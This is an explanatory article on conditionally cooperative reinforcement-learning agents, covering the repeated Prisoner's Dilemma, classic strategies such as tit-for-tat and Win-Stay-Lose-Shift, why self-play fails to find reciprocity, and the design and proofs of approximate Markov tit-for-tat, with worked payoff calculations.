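# Conditionally cooperative reinforcement-learning agents

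## Social dilemmas, tit-for-tat and why ordinary self-play falls short

Conditionally cooperative reinforcement-learning agents are programs that cooperate with a partner as long as the partner cooperates with them. They start by cooperating, stop when the partner exploits them, and later cooperate again. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. Programs trained this way have beaten the best human players at Go, where one side's gain is the other side's loss.

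Unlike Go, many interactions are social dilemmas, in which everyone gains from mutual cooperation but each player gains more by exploiting a cooperator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes an early example from David Hume, in which two farmers could help each other with the harvest. One field ripens today and the other tomorrow, and whoever receives help first has no selfish reason to return it, so both harvest alone and lose part of the crop. Two programs that each learn only to maximise their own reward tend to fail to cooperate in the same way, while a program that always cooperates is easily exploited. Conditional cooperation is the obvious middle course, and game theorists had worked out its simplest forms decades before anyone trained a neural network to do it.

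### The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and its classic strategies

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets the reward R = 3. If both defect, each gets the punishment P = 1. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation payoff T = 5 and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S = 0. In a single round, defecting is better whatever the other player does, since it gives 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Two selfish players therefore get 1 each, although both would get 3 if they cooperated.

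Repetition changes this, provided the players do not know which round is the last. If they know, they will defect in that round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the one before, and so on back to the first. Theorists therefore usually assume that the game continues after each round with a fixed probability. It makes little mathematical difference if they assume instead that players weight the next round's payoff by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

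Three strategies for the repeated game matter most here. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move. Grim Trigger cooperates until the first defection and then always defects. Win-Stay-Lose-Shift, also called Pavlov, repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and changes it after a 1 or 0, so it cooperates exactly when both players made the same move in the previous round. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund argued for it in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993).

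Tit-for-tat became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. It won both, the second against a field of 63 entries whose designers had all seen the results of the first. Axelrod credited four properties: tit-for-tat is never the first to defect, it retaliates, it forgives, and a partner can easily see what it is doing. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) used this list as a specification for trained agents, which were to be simple to understand, cooperative at first, provokable and forgiving.

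The list holds up better as a specification than as a recipe for winning, because a strategy's score depends on which other strategies enter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that when Axelrod's tournament was rerun about twenty years later, tit-for-tat finished fourteenth of fifty, and the top two entries were far less simple.

### How much patience cooperation needs

A threat of future punishment only works on a player who cares about the future. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works out how much for exactly the payoffs above. Against Grim Trigger, a player who always cooperates collects 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − γ) in total. A player who defects collects 5 once and 1 ever after, worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good when

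γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 2/4 = 1/2.

At γ = 0.4 cooperation is worth 5.0 and defection 5.67. At γ = 0.6 the figures are 7.5 and 6.5.

Tit-for-tat requires a more patient partner than Grim Trigger does, because it answers one defection with only one. Steady defection earns the same against both strategies, so it stops being attractive at the same point, γ = 1/2. But a partner that alternates between defection and cooperation collects 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a total of 5/(1 − γ²). This exceeds the 3/(1 − γ) from steady cooperation whenever γ is below (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3. At γ = 0.6, steady cooperation is worth 7.5, steady defection 6.5 and alternation 7.81, so alternation is best. At γ = 0.8, they are worth 15, 9 and 13.89, so cooperation is best.

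Garrido-Merchán reaches the same answer with an approach closer to machine learning. If the partner is certain to play tit-for-tat, the only part of the past that matters is the agent's own last move, which the partner is about to copy. This leaves a decision problem with two states and two actions, which standard reinforcement-learning methods solve immediately. With a discount factor of γ = 0.6, the best policy is again to alternate, defecting when the partner is about to cooperate and cooperating when the partner is about to defect. A learning agent facing a fixed conditional cooperator will exploit any weakness in the punishment, so the cooperator's designer has to set the severity of punishment with the learning agent's discount factor in mind.

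For patient players, the difficulty is that the game has too many Nash equilibria, which are pairs of strategies that are best replies to each other. By the folk theorem, if the players are patient enough, almost any pair of average payoffs can arise in some equilibrium, as long as the players can reach it by mixing the four outcomes and it gives each of them more than 1, the payoff a player can secure against a hostile partner. Full cooperation at (3, 3) qualifies, but so does the lopsided (4.3, 1.01), and permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium. So learning that two agents "reached an equilibrium" of this game gives us almost no information about whether they cooperate.

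### Mistakes, and whether tit-for-tat is an equilibrium

Suppose now that each player makes the opposite of its intended move with some small probability ε. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates in the next round, the first retaliates in the round after that, and they continue to take turns defecting. A second error may bring them back to cooperation, but it may just as well lead to mutual defection, as Sigmund (1998) points out in *The Social Life of Automata*.

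The long-run average follows from a short argument. Each move copies the partner's previous move, which in turn copied one's own move two rounds back. The game therefore splits into two separate chains of copies, and every copy comes out wrong with probability ε. After n copies, a chain that began with cooperation still carries cooperation with probability

(1 + (1 − 2ε)^n)/2,

which tends to one half however small ε is. With two independent chains, each cooperative half of the time, the four outcomes become equally likely and the average payoff falls from 3 to (5 + 3 + 1 + 0)/4 = 2.25. Two players tossing coins would earn as much. The decline does take time. With one slip in a hundred moves, the chance of cooperation is still about 75 per cent after 35 rounds, so a game of twenty rounds suffers only moderately, whereas in a game of several hundred steps the damage is nearly complete.

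In evolving populations, where successful strategies spread, tit-for-tat has a further weakness. Yi, Baek and Choi (2016), in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, describe how a tit-for-tat population drifts towards unconditional cooperation, which eventually lets defectors return. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) considers all deterministic strategies that respond only to the partner's last move. It finds that repetition strongly favours cooperation among them when there are no errors, but that any error at all removes this advantage.

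One repair is generous tit-for-tat, which always answers cooperation with cooperation and forgives a defection with a fixed probability. If that probability is too high, the other player gains by defecting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the safe maximum as the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P). With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, this is one third, although the entry prints 25 per cent.

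Win-Stay-Lose-Shift repairs mistakes differently. After an accidental defection, the cheated player scores 0 and switches to defection, while the offender scores 5 and defects again. Both then score 1 and switch back to cooperation. Sigmund shows that this strategy is stable when 2R > T + P. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, both sides equal 6, so a partner who discounts the future even slightly gains by cheating, earning 5 + γ over two rounds instead of 3 + 3γ. Against a steady defector, Win-Stay-Lose-Shift cooperates every second round and scores 0 each time.

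Errors of perception cause a related problem. When a player sees only a noisy signal of its partner's move, any rule that punishes defection will sometimes treat a cooperating partner as a defector.

Slips also explain an apparent disagreement between the sources. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls tit-for-tat a Nash equilibrium with itself when the players are patient enough. Lerer and Peysakhovich write that two tit-for-tat players are not in equilibrium, because the best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate always. As long as nobody has defected, tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation produce identical moves, so neither does better and the encyclopedia is right. After a defection, the two strategies differ. A player who has just been exploited by a tit-for-tat partner can retaliate and get 5 and then 0, or let it pass and get 3 and then 3. With discounting, retaliating is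 worth 5 and letting it pass is worth 3 + 3γ, so letting it pass is better when γ exceeds 2/3. When γ is below 2/3, a player does better by defecting unprovoked, as the alternating cheat showed.

Tit-for-tat therefore relies on a threat that a patient, reward-maximising player would rather not carry out. An equilibrium is called subgame perfect if its strategies remain best replies in every situation, including those that only a mistake could bring about, and tit-for-tat does not meet this condition. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026), drawing on earlier work, lists the equilibria among strategies that remember one round as Win-Stay-Lose-Shift, a one-round version of Grim Trigger, and constant defection.

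### From labelled moves to courses of action

In the Prisoner's Dilemma the two moves come with names. Most games offer no such help, and the standard way to describe them is the Markov game, a game played over many steps in which the players' joint actions determine the rewards and the next state. Lerer and Peysakhovich define it, for two players, by four things:

- a set of states s;
- a set of actions for each player;
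- a transition function τ(s, a₁, a₂), which gives the probabilities of the next state;
- a reward function R_i(s, a₁, a₂) for each player i.

A policy π_i gives the probability of each action in each state. The value V^i(s, π₁, π₂) is the discounted reward that player i can expect from state s onwards when the players follow π₁ and π₂. The Q function gives the same expectation when player i first takes action a and both players then follow their policies. The difference between the Q values of two actions in the same state is how much more or less reward player i can expect from taking one instead of the other.

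*Robust Learning for Repeated Stochastic Games via Meta-Gaming* (Crandall, 2014) illustrates cooperation in such a game with two players who share a small electricity grid day after day. Each has tasks with time windows, power needs and values, and if their combined demand exceeds the supply, a blackout empties the storage. Player 2 can run a task worth 22.2 early in the morning only if Player 1 delays a task worth 7.0 until hour 6. Player 1 can run a task worth 20.2 in the last hour of the day only if Player 2 gives up a task worth 5.7 in the hour before.

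In this game, which has 2,033 distinct stages, cooperation is a pattern of restraint over a day, and defection is also a pattern of play. No single action counts as cooperation, since switching on a task may be harmless at one hour and a breach at another. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore define cooperation at the level of policies. A pair of policies is cooperative if it maximises the sum of the two players' values, and the game is a social dilemma if no such pair is an equilibrium.

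Crandall had two learning algorithms play the grid game against copies of themselves. One used reinforcement learning with a model of the game, and the other used counterfactual regret minimisation, a method best known from poker programs. Both chose their actions based only on the current stage, because including past play would have created too many situations to handle. Both settled into play in which the tasks worth 20.2 and 22.2 never ran. A third algorithm, which computed a fair division in advance and punished departures from it, did much better against itself, but it could not adapt to a partner that aimed for a different arrangement.

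The two learners failed for a reason that applies to every Markov game. A policy maps the current state to an action, so if today's state looks the same whether the partner held back or cheated yesterday, the policy must respond the same way, and the partner gains nothing by holding back. An agent needs memory to reward a partner's cooperation with later cooperation. This memory can be a full record of play, the internal state of a recurrent neural network (one that carries information from step to step), or a running total defined by the designer. Garrido-Merchán notes that in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a policy that ignores the past can sustain only mutual defection, while a single bit of memory is enough for Grim Trigger or tit-for-tat.

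### Three scores for a conditional cooperator

If actions carry no labels, one cannot judge an agent by counting its cooperative moves. Lerer and Peysakhovich judge it by payoffs. Write S₁(X, Y) and S₂(X, Y) for the average rewards of players 1 and 2 when player 1 follows policy X and player 2 follows policy Y. Let C stand for the cooperative policy and D for the defecting policy, the one an agent learns when it pursues only its own reward. Then:

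- SelfMatch(X) = S₁(X, X), the payoff against a copy of oneself;
- Safety(X) = S₁(X, D) − S₁(D, D), the loss to a defector compared with mutual defection;
- IncentC(X) = S₂(X, C) − S₂(X, D), the partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting.

Higher is better for all three. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is simple enough to calculate them by hand. The figures below are long-run averages per round with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The second column gives SelfMatch for players who sometimes make mistakes, in the limit as the error rate approaches zero.

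| Strategy | SelfMatch | SelfMatch with rare slips | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 3 | −1 | −2 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 2.25 | 0 | 2 |
| Grim Trigger | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Win-Stay-Lose-Shift | 3 | 3 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (forgives one third) | 3 | 3 | −0.33 | 0.67 |

Tit-for-tat and Grim Trigger work well when neither player defects by accident. When accidental defections occur, the strategies in the table that recover fully are also the ones that lose something to a defector. Contrite tit-for-tat, which Sigmund describes, avoids this trade-off by accepting punishment after its own accidental defection. But if one player wrongly believes that the other has defected, both keep punishing each other, each believing the punishment is justified.

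IncentC only compares a partner who always cooperates with one who always defects, so it would not reveal that alternating between defection and cooperation earns more against tit-for-tat than always cooperating when γ is below 2/3. A better check is to train a selfish learner against the agent and see what strategy it finds.

### What self-play finds on its own

A training method may not find a strategy even if that strategy scores well. The natural method to try is self-play, which trains an agent against copies of itself, or against partners that learn alongside it, in the hope that reciprocity emerges because it earns more reward. Programs learned to play Go through self-play.

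Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) tested ordinary self-play in a setting about as favourable to cooperation as possible. Each player scored 0 for mutual defection and 1 for mutual cooperation. A player who defected on a cooperator scored w, and the cooperator lost s = 1.5w, so mutual cooperation always gave the highest total. The game ended with probability 0.05 after each round. The agents remembered only the previous round, so a policy consisted of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each combination of previous moves. Such policies can represent tit-for-tat, Grim Trigger and Win-Stay-Lose-Shift. Every game began as if both players had just cooperated. The agents learned by policy gradient, which adjusts the probabilities in the direction that raises the expected reward.

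They found that lasting cooperation emerged reliably only when the temptation payoff was 0.5, below the payoff of 1 for mutual cooperation, so the game was no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) likewise finds that ordinary policy gradient in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma stays close to the minimum level of cooperation.

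Impatience cannot explain why the learners did not learn to cooperate. A stopping probability of 0.05 corresponds to γ = 0.95, and with these payoffs Grim Trigger can sustain cooperation when γ is at least (w − 1)/w, which is below 0.95 for every temptation w under 20. Cooperation was therefore an equilibrium. Lerer and Peysakhovich explain the result by the size of basins of attraction, the sets of starting points from which learning reaches a given outcome. Memory makes cooperative equilibria possible, but constant defection remains an equilibrium and, because it is simple, often has the larger basin.

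Biologists' simulations look more hopeful for cooperation because a few tit-for-tat mutants can spread through an evolving population of defectors. The mutants lose one round to each defector but gain from cooperating with one another over many rounds. A learner that trains with only one partner has no group of fellow tit-for-tat players to cooperate with.

Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) give the arithmetic behind this in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*. In their version of the game, a player who cooperates loses c and gives the partner b. A strategy consists of p, the chance of cooperating after the partner cooperated, and q, the chance after the partner defected. The difference r = p − q measures reciprocity, and is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for a player who ignores the partner's moves. If player 1 cooperates slightly more often in the long run, player 2 cooperates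 more often by r₂ times that amount, where r₂ is player 2's reciprocity. For each extra unit of cooperation, player 1 therefore loses c and gets back b·r₂, which is a net gain only if r₂ > c/b. An untrained policy that barely responds to its partner has r close to 0. Each learner's best small change is then to lower both p and q, so the reciprocity that would make cooperation worthwhile never builds up.

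In the same study, Wolfe and Plotkin simulated populations of 2,500 selfish gradient learners in which everyone played everyone. With one common learning rate, the population ended in constant defection. With learning rates spread between 0.01 and 0.39, it ended in generous tit-for-tat. Slow learners still had high reciprocity after the fast ones had lost theirs, so cooperating with them could become advantageous again. Small random noise in the updates had a similar effect in a population, but two noisy learners alone still ended in mutual defection. So selfish learners fail to sustain cooperation in pairs and in populations that are too uniform, but not in every setting.

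Martucci and colleagues quantify the basins of attraction in a simplified version of the game. Players can respond only to whether both cooperated in the last round, so there are only four deterministic policies. Whether one-round Grim Trigger is an equilibrium depends on the payoffs, the discount factor and the rate of random exploration. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and no exploration, their formula gives the familiar threshold of 1/2 for the discount factor. The threshold rises to about 0.56 if the learners choose at random in a tenth of the rounds.

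Where Grim Trigger and constant defection are both equilibria, learners that jump to their best reply reach Grim Trigger from a quarter of the starting points and defection from three quarters. If they move towards the best reply gradually, Grim Trigger's share can be anywhere from 1/16 to 3/4, depending on how much the learners stand to gain from one action over another. Gradual learning enlarges the basin of whichever strategy those gains favour, which may be defection.

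A reported rate of cooperation therefore depends on the learning algorithm, the agent's memory and the discount factor together, as Garrido-Merchán insists. An experiment that finds defection at γ = 0.4 and cooperation at γ = 0.6 may show only that the discount factor crossed the threshold of 1/2. Comparing an agent with memory to one without tests which strategies each can represent, whatever their learning rules. Lerer and Peysakhovich's self-play experiment largely avoids this objection, because its agents had enough memory (one round) and a high enough discount factor (γ = 0.95) to sustain cooperation, so the failure lay in the learning process. They responded by no longer relying on self-play to discover reciprocity. Instead, they trained separate cooperative and defecting policies, the cooperative one on the sum of both players' rewards, and wrote the rule for switching between them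 by hand.

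## Approximate Markov tit-for-tat: how the agent is built

Lerer and Peysakhovich posted the resulting design, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), in July 2017 and revised it in March 2018. It extends tit-for-tat to Markov games, using trained policies and simulations in place of exact values, which nobody can compute in a large game.

An amTFT agent does all its learning before the game starts. At every step of play, it estimates how much the partner gained by not cooperating and adds this to a running total. Once the total passes a threshold, the agent plays its defecting policy for a number of steps that depends on how much the partner gained, then goes back to cooperating.

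### Two rounds of self-play

The designer runs self-play twice in the same game, changing only the rewards. Under the selfish schedule, each learner receives its own reward, r₁ or r₂, and training produces the defecting policy π^D. Under the summed schedule, both learners receive r₁ + r₂, and training produces the cooperative policy π^C. Each policy has two versions, one for each player's position.

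Summing the rewards removes the dilemma. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting against a cooperator lowers the pair's total from 6 to 5, so both learners now lose by it. The selfish run produces defection, as ordinary self-play does, and the agent uses it as a punishment, though it would be a poor way to treat a friendly partner. Punishing this way is also fairly safe, because if the two defecting policies are best replies to each other, an agent facing a partner that plays π^D can do no better than play π^D itself.

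Neither run needs a new learning algorithm, so the method should work wherever self-play already produces competent players. Training on the sum of the players' rewards can still fail to reach the highest total. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) re-implemented amTFT and tested it on games including a repeated one in which the players have to choose the same move. Matching on one move gives them 4 and 1, and matching on the other gives them 2 and 2. Some of the runs trained on the sum settled on 2 and 2, a total of 4 when 5 was available, and the researchers discarded those policies.

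### The debit

With both policies in hand, the agent needs a way to tell whether its partner is cooperating. It cannot simply check whether the partner's action matches the one π^C recommends, since many departures are harmless. It asks instead what the departure was worth to the partner. Call the agent player 1 and the partner player 2. If the agent plays its cooperative action a₁ in state s and the partner plays a₂, the partner's debit is

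d = Q₂(s, a₁, a₂) − Q₂(s, a₁, π₂^C(s)).

Q₂ is the partner's expected reward if both players follow their cooperative policies from the next step on. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection has a debit of 5 − 3 = 2, and cooperation 0.

The debit measures what the partner gains, which can be very different from what the agent loses. If Player 2 in Crandall's electricity grid runs its task worth 5.7 and so blocks Player 1's task worth 20.2, the debit is 5.7, provided that nothing else changes. This is the right quantity for deterrence, because a punishment only has to outweigh the partner's gain. But the agent records no debit when the partner harms it, through clumsiness or spite, without gaining anything.

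It also means that the agent must know the partner's reward function. Stastny and colleagues point out that amTFT needs this knowledge during the game as well as in training. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) present a variant that does not need it in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*. Their agent uses its own cooperative Q function to compare the value that follows from the partner's actual action with the value it would expect if the partner followed the agent's cooperative policy. This Q function gives some weight to the partner's interests, which the agent estimates by putting itself in the partner's position. The estimate assumes that the two players have the same actions and face the same kind of game, although their payoffs may differ in size.

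### Estimating the debit with paired rollouts

Estimating Q₂ with a neural network trained alongside the policies has two problems. The summed run does not supply such a network directly, because its value estimates describe the total reward and the debit needs the partner's share. A separate network for that share would give biased estimates, as Lerer and Peysakhovich discuss in an appendix. Cooperative play contains few defections, so a network trained on it is least reliable for the actions that matter most here. Because the agent adds up debits over the whole game, even a tiny bias grows, and an error of 0.01 per step in the same direction reaches 1 after a hundred steps.

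The agent therefore estimates the debit with rollouts, which are simulated continuations of the game. It runs two sets of rollouts from a copy of the current state. The partner starts with the action it really took in one set and with the action π^C recommends in the other. After that first step, both simulated players follow π^C. The estimated debit is the difference between the partner's average rewards in the two sets.

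If the simulator is accurate and the rollouts are long enough, this estimate has no systematic error, but reducing its random error takes many rollouts. Suppose the partner's total reward has a standard deviation of 2 across continuations. With M independent pairs, the estimated debit has a standard deviation of 2√(2/M), so reducing this to 0.1 takes 800 pairs at every step of the game. Using the same random events in both halves of a pair can reduce the number of pairs considerably, as long as the two continuations stay similar.

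In Stastny and colleagues' implementation, long rollouts made the debit so noisy that the agent treated cooperating partners as defectors. They instead computed the debit without rollouts, as the partner's immediate reward from its actual action minus its immediate reward from a simulated cooperative action. This takes little computation and gives a steadier estimate, and it suits games in which exploitation is rewarded immediately, but it misses later gains. A partner that spends ten steps moving into position to take something has a debit of zero until it takes it, and a partner that gives up a small reward now to secure a large one later may even look generous.

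### The running total and the threshold

A single debit is weak evidence, so the agent adds each one to a running total W and acts only when W exceeds a threshold T.

Each debit is, on average, the partner's reward in this step, plus the value of cooperating from the next state, minus the value of cooperating from the current state. When the agent adds up the debits without discounting, the values of the intermediate states cancel. This leaves the reward that the partner has collected so far, plus what it can still expect from cooperation, minus what it could have expected at the start. As long as the agent itself keeps to π^C, W is therefore an estimate of the partner's profit from not cooperating, and T is the profit that the agent will tolerate. A partner that knows T can gain slightly less than T by defecting once and then cooperate from then on.

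W can also fall below zero, though not in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the only departure from cooperation is profitable. In richer games, a partner can do worse for itself than π^C would, and the agent then records a credit. Suppose a partner loses 10 points of its own reward through bad play, then starts exploiting the agent, each time gaining 2 points and reducing the agent's reward by 3. It can do this five times before W returns to zero, and the agent loses 15 points. A calculating partner has no reason to build up this credit on purpose, since it must first give up every point it later gains. The risk comes from partners that change, such as a learner that plays badly at first and later discovers exploitation.

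Morri and colleagues prevent this by never letting the total fall below zero. With δ for the shortfall at each step, their total is

G_t = max{0, G_{t−1} + δ_t},

a formula known as CUSUM that engineers have long used to detect when a process has changed. Its drawback is that lucky errors no longer offset unlucky ones. Take a partner that always cooperates, a threshold of 1 and independent estimation errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 per step. A standard approximation gives a running total that may go negative a chance of about 30 per cent of passing the threshold at some point in the first hundred steps. For the total that stops at zero, the chance is slightly above one half. So a designer who removes the credit should also raise the threshold.

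### How long to punish

When W passes T, the agent has to choose the number of punishing steps, k. Let L_k be the discounted reward that the partner loses, counted from the step of its offence, if both players follow π^D for the next k steps and π^C afterwards, when they could have followed π^C throughout. The agent takes the smallest k for which

L_k > αW.

The factor α is greater than 1 and provides a safety margin, since both sides of the inequality are estimates. (The paper prints the condition with the sign of the difference reversed. The version here is the one the proof uses.) The agent can also estimate L_k with rollouts. Stastny and colleagues used 20-step rollouts for this, although they had stopped using rollouts to estimate the debit.

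In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and α = 1.5, a partner that defects once gains 2, so its loss must exceed 1.5 × 2 = 3. Each punishing step gives it 1 instead of 3. The first lowers its discounted return by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which is too little. The second lowers it by a further 0.81 × 2 = 1.62, bringing the loss to 3.42, so the agent punishes for two steps. Over the three steps, the partner receives 5 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 6.71, instead of the 8.13 it would have received from continued cooperation.

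In this game, a punishment of k steps makes the partner lose L_k = 2γ(1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ). Even under endless punishment, the partner loses only 2γ/(1 − γ), which is 18 at γ = 0.9 and 3 at γ = 0.6. For the more impatient partner (γ = 0.6), no finite punishment satisfies the condition at α = 1.5, and six steps are needed at α = 1.4. At γ = 1/2, which is also the limit for Grim Trigger, the largest possible loss equals the gain of 2.

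The calculation depends on the partner's discount factor, γ, which the agent has to assume. Two steps of punishment deter a defection only if γ + γ² > 1, which requires γ to be above about 0.62. If the agent assumes γ = 0.9 but the partner's γ is 0.5, the partner gains 2 by defecting and loses only 1.5 from the punishment, so it is better off defecting.

Lerer and Peysakhovich's pseudocode puts these pieces together as follows.

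1. While the punishment counter b is zero, play π^C and add the partner's debit to W.
2. If W exceeds T, set b to the punishment length and set W back to zero.
3. While b is above zero, play π^D, reduce b by one at each step and leave W unchanged.
4. When b reaches zero, play π^C again.

In the text, the punishment has to outweigh αW, where W is the partner's accumulated gain, but in the pseudocode the agent sets the counter from αT, where T is the threshold. This makes little difference when many small debits push W just past T, but it matters when a single large offence pushes W well past it. In the example above with T = 1, the punishment would only have to exceed 1.5, so the agent would stop after one step. That step reduces the partner's payoff by 1.8, less than the 2 it gained, so the partner would still gain by defecting at every opportunity. Implementations should therefore use W.

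### Why a selfish partner cooperates

Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that, under four assumptions, a partner maximises its reward against such an agent by following π^C while the agent cooperates and π^D while the agent punishes. If the partner does this, both players cooperate throughout, since the agent starts by cooperating.

*Interchangeable cooperative policies.* A game may have several pairs of policies that maximise the total reward. The theorem requires that one player's policy from any such pair works equally well with the other player's policy from another. Two robots meeting in a narrow corridor violate this condition if it is optimal for both to keep left or for both to keep right, because a robot that keeps left will block one that keeps right. Under other definitions of cooperation, such as equal rewards, there are more ways for two cooperative policies to be incompatible.

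*The defecting policy is the best reply during punishment.* When the agent plays π^D for k steps and then π^C, the partner must be unable to do better than by doing the same. This is stricter than requiring π^D to be a best reply to an agent that plays π^D forever. In a game played on a map, for example, a partner could use the punishment phase to walk up to the agent's resources and be in place when cooperation resumes. Lerer and Peysakhovich discuss how to relax this assumption in an appendix. Deterrence requires only that the partner lose more than it gained, even if it makes the best possible use of the punishment phase, and a designer could choose k on that basis.

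From every state that an offence can lead to, there must be some k for which the loss from punishment, L_k, exceeds the gain from the offence. This condition fails if the partner can take something so valuable that it no longer needs cooperation, or if the game is about to end.

Without noise, the agent sees every action and knows the exact values, so it punishes every profitable departure and nothing else. The threshold can then be zero.

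The proof starts by holding the agent's rule fixed, so the partner faces an ordinary single-player decision problem. Each situation in that problem consists of the state s and the number b of punishing steps that remain. Garrido-Merchán stresses that treating another player as part of the environment is exact only while that player's behaviour stays fixed. An amTFT agent meets this condition because it does not learn during play.

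By the one-deviation principle, a policy is optimal in a discounted problem of this kind if the player cannot gain by changing one action in one situation and then returning to the policy. The policy to check is the one in the theorem, π^C when b is zero and π^D when b is positive.

Suppose first that b is positive. The agent will play π^D until the counter runs out, whatever the partner does, so the partner cannot change how long the punishment lasts. By the second assumption, the partner's best reply is then π^D, so no single deviation benefits the partner.

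Now suppose that b is zero and the partner considers some other action. If both players cooperated afterwards, switching to that action would by definition gain the partner the debit d. If d is zero or negative, the partner gains nothing by switching. If d is positive, the agent punishes for k steps and the partner loses L_k, which exceeds αd and therefore d, so the net change, d − L_k, is negative. No single deviation benefits the partner in either situation, so the policy is optimal.

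The fourth assumption matters most, because the agent is designed for games in which it has only estimates. If T is set above zero to allow for noise, the partner can keep a profit of up to T. The proof also doesn't cover cases where a cooperating partner is punished by mistake, because its assumptions rule this out.

### A partner that never stops defecting

The theorem describes a partner that responds to incentives. A partner that always defects will exploit the agent every time it returns to cooperation. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and k = 2, the agent receives 0, 1 and 1 in each cycle of three steps, while mutual defection would give it 1 at every step, so its Safety score is −1/3. The defector receives 5, 1 and 1, an average of 2.33 compared with the 3 it would get by cooperating, so IncentC is 2/3. Generous tit-for-tat with a forgiveness rate of one third has the same scores because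 it also cooperates a third of the time against a steady defector.

Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest raising α each time the partner exploits the agent's return to cooperation. If α starts at 1.5 and doubles after every offence, with γ = 0.9, the first punishment lasts 2 steps, the second 4 and the third 11. By the fourth offence α is 12, and the punishment would have to reduce the partner's payoff by 24, but even endless defection can reduce it by only 18. No finite k is then long enough, and the natural continuation is to defect forever. The agent has lost four points, whereas with α fixed at 1.5 it would lose one point every three steps indefinitely. However, it has also turned into Grim Trigger, so a slow learner that was about to discover the advantage of cooperating can no longer restore cooperation.

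A later method takes the opposite approach and gradually stops punishing a partner that does not respond. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) divide play into time windows and count how often a partner defects in each. The agent at first punishes every defection it detects. Its probability of punishing then falls with the share of past windows in which punishment failed to reduce defection.

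The two recommendations fit different kinds of punishment. In Tang and colleagues' games, punishment is a fine on top of the ordinary rewards, and the agent that imposes it also loses reward, so fining an agent that will never change is a waste. An amTFT agent punishes by playing π^D, which is also its best defence against a steady defector, so it loses reward by trying to make peace. Tang and colleagues tested their adaptive probability in a four-player snow-clearing game, where the total reward was 119.6 with it and 119.5 without it. We can learn little from this test about how well giving up on defectors works, because the agents all trained together with the same method and had mostly learned to cooperate, which left few incorrigible defectors.

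### Closer to Win-Stay-Lose-Shift than to tit-for-tat

amTFT differs from tit-for-tat in how a punishment ends. Tit-for-tat resumes cooperation only after the partner has cooperated, so the partner must first accept a round of being exploited. An amTFT agent resumes cooperation after k steps whatever the partner does, and the partner does best to defect until then. Lerer and Peysakhovich liken their agent to Win-Stay-Lose-Shift, which also returns to cooperation after a round of mutual defection.

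amTFT most clearly resembles Win-Stay-Lose-Shift in the Prisoner's Dilemma with k = 1 and a low threshold. Both strategies cooperate after mutual cooperation, defect after being exploited, and cooperate again after mutual defection. They make the same moves against a steady defector, so they have the same Safety and IncentC scores. They differ only after the agent has defected and the partner has cooperated, when Win-Stay-Lose-Shift, having just scored 5, defects again and amTFT returns to cooperating.

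When one of two Win-Stay-Lose-Shift agents defects by mistake, the pair returns to cooperation because that agent defects again. An amTFT agent doesn't track its own defections, so it cooperates after its mistake. Its partner then defects, and the agent records a debit against the partner.

### Can two such agents punish each other in turn?

The trace below is worked out by hand from the pseudocode, and Lerer and Peysakhovich do not report it as an experimental result. Two copies of the agent, A and B, play the Prisoner's Dilemma with k = 2 and a threshold low enough for one defection to pass it. Both are cooperating when A has a false alarm. Each agent sees the other's action at the end of a step and reacts from the next step on.

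| Step | A plays | B plays | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defect | cooperate | B's total passes T, so B will punish in steps 2 and 3 |
| 2 | defect | defect | Both are punishing, so neither updates its total |
| 3 | cooperate | defect | A's total passes T, so A will punish in steps 4 and 5 |
| 4 | defect | cooperate | The same situation as in step 1 |

The pattern repeats forever, and each agent averages 2 per step instead of the 3 it would get if both cooperated. The agents cannot resynchronize as long as their punishments are equally long, because whichever agent finishes first sees the other still defecting and starts a full punishment of k steps, while the other has at most k − 1 left.

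In this game, raising the threshold T does not stop an identical agent from retaliating when it is punished. A punishment severe enough to satisfy the condition, and so deter defection, lowers the punished player's payoff by more than αT. Each of its k steps lowers that payoff by at most 2, so 2k is larger than T. As long as the punished player is still cooperating, it records a debit of 2 for each step, so its total passes the threshold before the punishment is over and it retaliates.

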